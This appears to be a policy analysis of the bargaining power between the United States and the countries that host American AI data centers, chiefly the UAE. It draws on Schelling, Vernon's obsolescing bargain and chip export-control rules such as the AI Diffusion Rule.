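The chance of retaliation is hard to estimate, partly because retaliation also hurts the side that carries it out. Freezing Emirati money could halt construction at American data centers and frighten other foreign investors. Schelling points out that carrying out a threat no longer serves its original purpose once the threat has failed, so both sides have an interest in finding an alternative. Emirati leaders might therefore expect Washington to settle rather than retaliate.

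Schelling's remedy is to divide a large threat into small ones. A recipient may doubt a donor's threat to end all foreign aid, because the break would hurt both sides, but the donor can credibly threaten to cut the aid a little after each misuse. Chip deliveries suit this approach well. Washington could hold back one month's chips after a minor violation in Qatar and release them once Qatar fixed the problem. It has made this harder in the UAE, where approved buyers no longer need a license for each shipment, so officials can't hold up a delivery by delaying its license.

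A host can use small steps too. The Emirati government might ask for more local engineers on site, then for a copy of the usage logs, then for a tenth of the computing time. Nobody would freeze $100 billion over a request for logs. Suppose each demand is worth $500 million to the UAE and the likely American response, a delayed shipment, would cost it $1 billion. Emirati leaders would go ahead unless they thought the chance of a response was at least 50%. Twelve such demands would gain the UAE as much as the $6 billion seizure, and no single demand would be serious enough to provoke the large retaliation.

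### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", his term for the way foreign investors lose bargaining power over time. Governments offer generous terms to attract investment in a mine or an oil field. Once the project is running, the company can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or rewrite the contract.

The same thing can happen between two companies. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) uses the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched the new capacity to other carmakers immediately or without cost. Klein calls such assets specific because they are worth much more inside one relationship than outside it.

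A data center is specific in the same way, and a host might exploit this by charging more for electricity instead of seizing the site. Marks reports a Saudi electricity price of 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour for cloud computing, compared with an average of about 9 cents for American industry. A data center drawing a constant gigawatt would pay about $420 million a year at the Saudi price. If the government raised that price to the American average, it would collect about $370 million more a year, and the developer would save nothing on electricity by moving home.

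Moving would also be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that companies should be willing to pay at least double American power prices to open a data center a year sooner. Its estimate of the cost of a year's delay, scaled up to a gigawatt, is over $5 billion. If moving cost a developer a year, the loss would equal more than 13 years of higher electricity bills.

Unlike a copper mine, a data center needs new chips every few years. At Epoch AI's prices, servers and networks account for about two thirds of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity. The host keeps the land, the building and the power supply, but replacements for the most expensive part come from companies that need the US government's permission to ship them. Marks notes that frontier training in particular depends on continuing access to new generations of chips.

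A hosted cluster also becomes less useful as a hostage as its chips age. Suppose Stargate UAE has 8% of OpenAI's compute when it is finished, nobody adds or replaces any chips there, and OpenAI's total compute quadruples every year. Losing the cluster at completion would set OpenAI back about three weeks. After one year, the cluster's share would fall to 2% and the setback to about five days. After two years, the setback would be little more than a day. Over the same period, Emirati officials would grow more eager for the next delivery of chips.

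The need for new chips therefore partly reverses the obsolescing bargain. The host is strongest just after a large delivery, when the developer depends on the new machines and the host doesn't yet need replacements. Its position weakens as the chips age and strengthens again if the developer installs new ones at the same site. A company or government worried about seizure should prefer steady deliveries to one large shipment.

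This works only if the host wants the newest chips. A government running ordinary services could use old ones for years. And if American developers ran short of power at home, a Gulf site's electricity supply could become harder to replace than its chips, which would return some of the advantage to the host.

The host also needs customers, and if its data centers are partly empty, it has to be careful about how it treats the ones it has. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034, but Marks doubts that Western demand will fill Gulf data centers. American AI companies have already committed most of their training work to other suppliers through 2027.

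### Control of the hubs

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a reason to expect the exchange of hostages to be lopsided. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), they argue that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and that states with authority over these hubs can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect").

Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. Iran had no comparable way to retaliate.

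Nvidia's chips give Washington a similar position, because it can make operators report who uses the chips and can stop deliveries. Stargate UAE is not a hub in this sense, because OpenAI will have most of its compute elsewhere, but it could become more like one for customers in the region. CSIS describes the Gulf as a gateway for AI services to the Middle East and Africa. If a Kenyan bank came to depend on a model running in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government might have more power over the bank than over OpenAI.

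But American control of the hub is incomplete. CSIS notes that compute, unlike oil, has no single point where one country can capture it, because it depends on chips, software, energy and data centers. Soliman's Middle East Institute report says the Gulf states could still pursue their AI plans without Washington, by a longer and more complicated route involving Beijing. An October 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls American leverage "fragile" and warns that without resilience and enforceable rules, the Gulf arrangements could become single points of failure or help America's adversaries.

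But Saudi Arabia and the UAE kept waiting for Nvidia chips despite the delays, so the Chinese alternative doesn't seem good enough to make a host give up American chips, though it may be enough for a host that has already lost them.

### Whether mutual hostages bring stability

The argument for stability is that each government expects to gain more from future deals than from a breach. Schelling thought this expectation alone made many agreements enforceable. The UAE wants several more gigawatts of data centers, and American companies want Emirati power and money, so both have a reason to keep to their agreements.

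The balance can last only if neither side can remove the other's power to punish it. Schelling made the same point about nuclear weapons, which deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. An Emirati government planning a seizure could first sell its American property and stockpile spare parts. Washington could prepare for a confrontation by having OpenAI move its important work back to the United States. Either preparation would weaken the other side's hold and, if noticed, give it a reason to act before its hostage was gone. Washington could hide its preparation more easily, since moving computing jobs attracts less attention than selling $100 billion of property.

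**Unequal stakes.** The UAE could lose its supply of chips, its American property and its protection against Iran. Washington would lose little more than three weeks of one company's work. The cluster would not restrain a president who expected to gain $2 billion in trade concessions by threatening the UAE's chips and counted only $500 million of OpenAI's possible losses as the country's own. This would be true even if he was certain that the UAE would close the cluster. These figures are illustrative too, but the hostages protect OpenAI from the UAE much more than they protect the UAE from Washington.

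Inequality doesn't necessarily lead to a breach. The UAE might give way, as it did when G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers. But a host that expected to keep giving way would want to become less dependent, for example by having its own engineers run the next cluster, which would make a later seizure more useful.

Rapid AI progress could make a host more willing to seize a cluster, because the prospect of future deals restrains it only if it expects those deals to be worth having. Suppose cooperation is worth $5 billion a year to the UAE, and seizing the cluster would gain it $6 billion. If its leaders expect cooperation to last another ten years, they would give up $50 billion by seizing the cluster. If they expect AI to settle the balance of power within a year, they would give up only $5 billion, which is less than the gain.

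The problem could also start earlier. If both sides know which deal will be the last, neither has a reason to honor it. Each can then expect the other to break it, which removes the reason to honor the deal before, and so on back to the present. Williamson notes that agreements held together only by future business unravel this way if the series has a known end, while agreements backed by hostages can hold for a limited time. Having its property frozen would still hurt the UAE after the last chip delivery. The threat of a freeze would deter Emirati leaders less if they thought winning the AI race would let them recover the property or make it unimportant.

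A seized cluster would take so long to restart that it probably would not decide the race, but deterrence could still fail if the host's leaders believed it would.

The threat of losing American chips can't deter an attack by Iran, which has no stake in Stargate UAE, has made no promise about it, and can't buy the chips anyway. An Iranian ultimatum to close the cluster could also outweigh the American threat. If defying Iran would cost the UAE $200 billion in damage and American retaliation for closing the cluster would cost it $100 billion, the UAE would lose less by closing it.

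An attack could also make the two partners suspect each other. If the cluster lost power during a quarrel between Washington and Abu Dhabi, American officials might not know whether Iranian hackers, an equipment fault or an Emirati order had caused it. Schelling worried about "the catalytic mischief of a third party" that wanted to start a war. He also distinguished inspections that catch the guilty from those that help the innocent prove their innocence. For a data center, inspections that help prove innocence might include shared readings from the power plants and a standing right for American engineers to examine a failure. The UAE would have good reason to offer both before a crisis, while there was time to set them up.

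American staff and equipment might discourage an attack by making Washington more likely to respond. Schelling thought that American troops in Europe, and perhaps even more their wives and children, worked this way, because the United States could hardly stay out of a war that endangered them. But American troops at Al Dhafra didn't keep Iran from attacking the base, so a few hundred engineers nearby may not deter Iran either.

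**Leaders who gain privately.** The model treats a country's gains and losses as its leaders' own. Suppose a ruler would personally receive $1 billion of the $6 billion gain from a seizure and bear only $2 billion of the $100 billion loss. He would be deterred only if he thought the chance of retaliation was at least 50%, instead of 6%. Sanctions on his own property could restore the threat. If Washington could take $50 billion of it, a 2% chance would be enough.

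Phenomenal World argues that President Trump's approach to the Gulf was "jointly aimed at self-enrichment" and at the dominance of American firms. If Emirati leaders believed that, they might doubt that he would punish a partner in his family's businesses. In the original example, the $6 billion seizure would become worthwhile if they lowered their estimate of the chance of retaliation from 30% to 3%.

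The same business ties give Sheikh Tahnoun something to lose, since his stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company is another asset Washington could freeze. But freezing it would also hurt the president's own family. A later president without that interest could freeze the stake much more easily, so seizing the hosted compute might then be riskier for the UAE.

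## Location as leverage among allies

Canada and Norway are very unlikely to seize an American data center, but either could ask for something in return for hosting one, such as guaranteed computing time, early access to new models, or a veto over some military uses of the site. Any of these would give the host some influence over another country's lead in AI.

In their Carnegie paper, Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a country or bloc that hosts a meaningful share of the world's AI compute to the oil exporters in OPEC. They think a host with even a single-digit percentage could do real damage if it could credibly take that compute offline. They also expect hosts to have "a substantial say" over which safety tests developers must run and how people may use the models.

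Hosting brings that kind of influence only if American developers need foreign sites, few countries can supply them, and the host can credibly threaten to withhold its own. The United States must also prefer sharing some influence to building elsewhere.

### Room at home

AI data centers will probably draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of generating capacity, and between 2000 and 2023 it added the equivalent of only about 50 gigawatts of steady supply. Local opposition is also growing. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma, states that had welcomed data centers, have proposed bills to block new ones.

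Developers have so far found room to build in the United States. The American share of the world's new compute has been rising, whereas a serious domestic shortage would have made it fall.

Developers need some foreign sites because many countries require companies to process certain data locally, and some services, such as live translation, may need a data center nearby. But these sites largely serve the host's own people and businesses, so closing one would hurt the host. Developers are much freer to choose where to train their models, and training matters more to the lead in AI.

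### Ten possible hosts

The financial model behind Carnegie's war scenarios places the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States. For each country, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the owner would spend on chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes over 12 years. They assumed that customers would use the chips 70% of the time and pay $10 an hour per chip at first, with the price falling as newer chips came out. These income assumptions are the same for every country, so the ranking depends on costs and on how soon the site opens.

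The model discounts future money by about 6% a year, so a dollar of profit arriving a year late counts for about 94 cents. An American site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life, and a one-year delay lowers that by about $550 million, or 5.5%. Most of this loss comes from the discount rate, since moving every payment back a year would lower the total by 5.7% (1 − 1/1.06). Doubling the price of electricity would reduce the site's value by less, about $441 million.

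The researchers estimated building times from finished and announced projects. The UAE is fastest, at about 22 months from approval to running chips, followed by the United States at 24, Britain at about 34, South Korea at 40 and Germany at 42. The estimates are rough and exclude early planning and land permits, and the UAE figure doesn't account for the war. The UAE and the United States rank first and second overall and Germany last, but fairly small changes in speed would alter the order at the top.

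| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| American projects take a year longer | The United States falls from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India |
| American projects take nine months less | The United States passes the UAE |
| Indian projects take a year less | India rises from fifth to second |
| War delays Emirati projects by a year and a half | The UAE falls from first to fourth |

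### What speed is worth to a host

A host that can open a site sooner can ask for more in return. By the model's rough estimate, a data center in the UAE is worth 3.5% more in peacetime than one in the United States, or $350 million for a $10 billion site. If the Emirati government demanded more than that in taxes or favors, the company would do better to build in Texas.

A host could ask for free computing time instead of money. In the model, a 5% rise in income adds about 8.5% to a site's value, because most of the costs stay the same. If a fall in income works the same way, giving away 1% of the computing time would lower the value by 1.7%. The UAE could therefore ask for about 2% of the computing time before its whole advantage disappeared. Even a host that could open a site a year before anyone else could ask for only about 3%.

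A leading developer would probably pay more than this. The model values computing time at its rental price, so it leaves out what a developer loses when a competitor releases a better AI model first. A government could also get far more computing time by paying for it, but then it would be an ordinary customer.

Competition between hosts further reduces what each can ask of developers. Finland, Canada and India all overtake the United States if American projects slip by a year, so all three must already be within about 5.5% of it. If Finland asked a developer for 3% of the computing time and Canada asked for nothing, Finland would need some other large advantage to win the project.

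A host would have more leverage with a much larger cluster, since few countries have a spare gigawatt of electricity. Even the Gulf could not supply everyone. Running 100 gigawatts of data centers constantly would take about 876 terawatt-hours a year, and the Gulf countries generated a combined total of just over 800 in 2023. If American sites filled up, a country with a gigawatt ready to connect could demand far more than 3%.

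### Refusing a site and closing one

A government loses little by refusing planning permission or a grid connection before anyone has built a site, but the developer can still go elsewhere at that stage. Some companies are reportedly choosing Belgium because the German grid is congested.

Once a cluster is running, the developer can't leave as easily, but an ally that closed a site of a few hundred megawatts would invite American retaliation and set a large developer back by only days. So an ally can most easily carry out its threat before the cluster is running, when the developer can still go elsewhere.

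The comparison with OPEC works better for several hosts acting together. Suppose five allies each host 6% of a developer's compute, and the developer's total compute quadruples every year. By the formula used earlier for Stargate UAE, one ally could set the developer back about 16 days by closing its site, and all five could set it back about three months. But each ally would do better by keeping its site open while the other four closed theirs, because the developer would then need that site more. For much the same reason, OPEC members have often pumped more oil than they agreed to.

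An ally also has to bargain with both the company and the US government, which can offer different things. A company in a hurry to build can offer jobs, taxes or computing time, but it can't give Norway a veto over American military policy. The US government could, but it would lose very little if the company had to build in Texas instead of Narvik. An ally is therefore more likely to get concessions from the company than influence over the United States.

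### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control where AI compute was located by dividing the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get none. Other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, faced limits. One aim was to let trusted companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

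A cloud company based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for "universal" status, which would let it build in many countries without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to keep most of its compute in the United States and allied countries. The rule, published by BIS, set the three limits below. The table applies them to an American company with 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google owned at the end of 2025. The last column assumes the company uses all these chips for its own AI and its compute grows fourfold a year.

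| Where the chips are | Most the company could put there | H100-equivalents | Setback if it lost them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one country outside the allied group | 7% | 350,000 | 0.6 months |
| All countries outside the allied group | 25% | 1.25 million | 2.5 months |
| Everywhere outside the United States | 50% | 2.5 million | 6 months |

The 7% limit would have kept any single Gulf government from setting such a company back by more than about three weeks. But the rule had no similar limit for individual allies, so an American company could have put half its chips in Canada. The rule relied on allies not using any leverage they might gain.

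These limits applied only to companies that took universal status, and they counted only chips that the company or its corporate group owned. A developer that rented its compute could have been more exposed. If four cloud companies had each put 7% of their chips in the UAE and OpenAI had rented all of those UAE chips, OpenAI could have had far more than 7% of its compute there.

G42 could not have received universal status, because the UAE was not one of the 18 allies. It could have applied for a national version, which allowed up to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years. Stargate UAE's planned 2 million H100-equivalents are more than six times that. An American owner would have needed about 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 2 million in Abu Dhabi and stay within the 7% limit. No company had that many at the end of 2025, though Google might by 2028 if its total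 tripled every year.

Companies with universal or national status also needed permission to train the most powerful closed models outside the allied group. They needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing their chips, so the rule's drafters clearly had in mind the danger Aschenbrenner had described. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* summarizes the goal as keeping countries in the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier.

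The limits on location were meant to keep most AI compute in the United States and the allied countries. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the researcher Lennart Heim said more than 75% of it was already there. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, compared the danger of compute moving elsewhere to the earlier loss of chip factories to Asia, and feared Americans would one day wonder "how our AI ended up in a desert".

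### What replaced the rule

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus the same week.

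In March 2026, officials considered requiring American permission for nearly all AI chip exports worldwide. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that this would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers and on what terms. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule about a week later, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

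BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule that restricts remote computing for Chinese companies, made the repeal formal. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. It does not appear to replace the old limits on how much of its compute a company may keep abroad.

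Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. If that leads to more American-run sites there, Malaysia will host more compute but have less control over it.

### Three plans for allied compute

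Carnegie's researchers propose a loose coalition of democracies. The United States would bring its developers, chips and money, and the allies would add sites and electricity, such as Canadian hydropower and Australian solar. Allies could also contribute capital, since Norway's state fund is about twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. In return, they would get investment, faster approval for cross-border projects, joint safety research and better access to chips. The researchers see the Diffusion Rule as one possible model but would prefer to negotiate a new version with allies.

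A democratic coalition would depend less on the Gulf but would still depend on the United States. The proposal offers allies easier access to chips and a place in discussions about AI rules. It does not guarantee them a share of an American cluster or access to unreleased models.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes dividing hosts more sharply, keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and giving other partners less powerful compute. Australia and Britain would become "trusted frontier AI partners" through AUKUS, their security pact with the United States, and help make up for American shortages of power and sites. Saudi Arabia and the UAE would continue to get large data centers, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

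Egan also wants to help partners use AI applications, partly to reduce their demand for frontier clusters of their own. That could suit a country that mostly wants better hospitals and factories, but it would leave the country dependent on models that others control. Australia and Britain would have a much more important role, since a frontier training run there could be hard to move. Still, Egan calls them partners without recommending that they get a set share of the computing time or a right to use the resulting model.

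The United States launched the Pax Silica group in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. New initiatives to expand it followed in June 2026, according to Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November 2026, officials from the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed the group's San Francisco Declaration, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes Israel, Qatar and the UAE as deepening their cooperation with Washington while it tries to reduce China's technological advantage.

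The United States and nine other countries agreed to work together against the theft and misuse of sensitive technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions. As described there, the agreement gives members no right to computing time or models.

Membership doesn't seem to guarantee access to chips either. BIS filed its new license requirement for Singapore on November 16, the day the reports about the declaration appeared. Qatar, which signed the same declaration, won its promise of chips a week later through its own deal with the Commerce Department. For now, a host's treatment depends much more on its separate dealings with Washington than on membership.

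### Hosting without influence

American companies already run much of the expensive compute abroad, and sceptics can point out that hosting it has given allies little influence over those companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a host country does not automatically control the models trained there. Even a model already running in the host country will fall behind unless its developer keeps updating it.

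Ireland is a small country whose influence over technology companies comes from their headquarters and EU law rather than from hosting their servers. Its data protection authority supervises several American companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin and they must obey EU law to serve European customers. They would still have to obey that law if they moved their servers to Finland.

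Britain got early access to American models without hosting the clusters behind them. In late 2024 its AI Safety Institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The institute had agreements with the companies and a team good enough to be useful to them. A country that wants to know what the next model can do might therefore learn more by hiring a hundred good researchers than by hosting a 100-megawatt data center.

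Hosting still has some value. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can tax a data center and require its operator to work with local companies. These powers can bring in money, skills and perhaps some computing time, but they fall well short of giving the host a say over the American lead in AI.

### Bargaining with more than a site

Allies would have more leverage if they bargained over location in the same negotiations as the other things American AI depends on, especially chipmaking equipment. A developer that dislikes the terms for a data center site near Groningen can build in Finland, but chip factories can buy the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips only from the Dutch company ASML. Japanese companies make other essential chipmaking tools.

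If machines from the Dutch company ASML stopped arriving at the factories that make Nvidia's and Google's chips, every American developer would eventually have fewer chips. China would lose much less, because it already can't buy ASML's best machines.

Withholding chipmaking tools works slowly, because factories would keep using the machines they have and existing clusters would keep running. Closing a data center takes minutes but mainly hurts one company. A government that could do both would have leverage in a sudden crisis and in a dispute lasting years.

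If the Netherlands used ASML as leverage, it would damage its most valuable company, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the San Diego-made light sources that ASML's advanced machines use. Norway would face a similar tradeoff. Its sovereign wealth fund could invest less in American technology companies, but it would have to give up what may be some of its best investments.

No ally has every input to AI compute. The Netherlands has chipmaking tools but limited room on its electricity grid, Canada has hydropower, Norway has money and electricity, and Taiwan and South Korea make the chips. To bargain together, they would have to agree on what to ask for and then refuse separate American offers. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the San Francisco Declaration, although they control two of the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to replace.

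A more modest bargain seems easier to reach. The Dutch government could approve a 500-megawatt cluster and promise steady deliveries of chipmaking tools for ten years. In return, Washington could promise chips for Dutch public research, and the developer could reserve 5% of the site's computing time for Dutch use at a fixed price. That share would equal 25 megawatts, enough for serious research but far too little to train a frontier model. The Netherlands would get some of the benefits of the American lead but little control over it.
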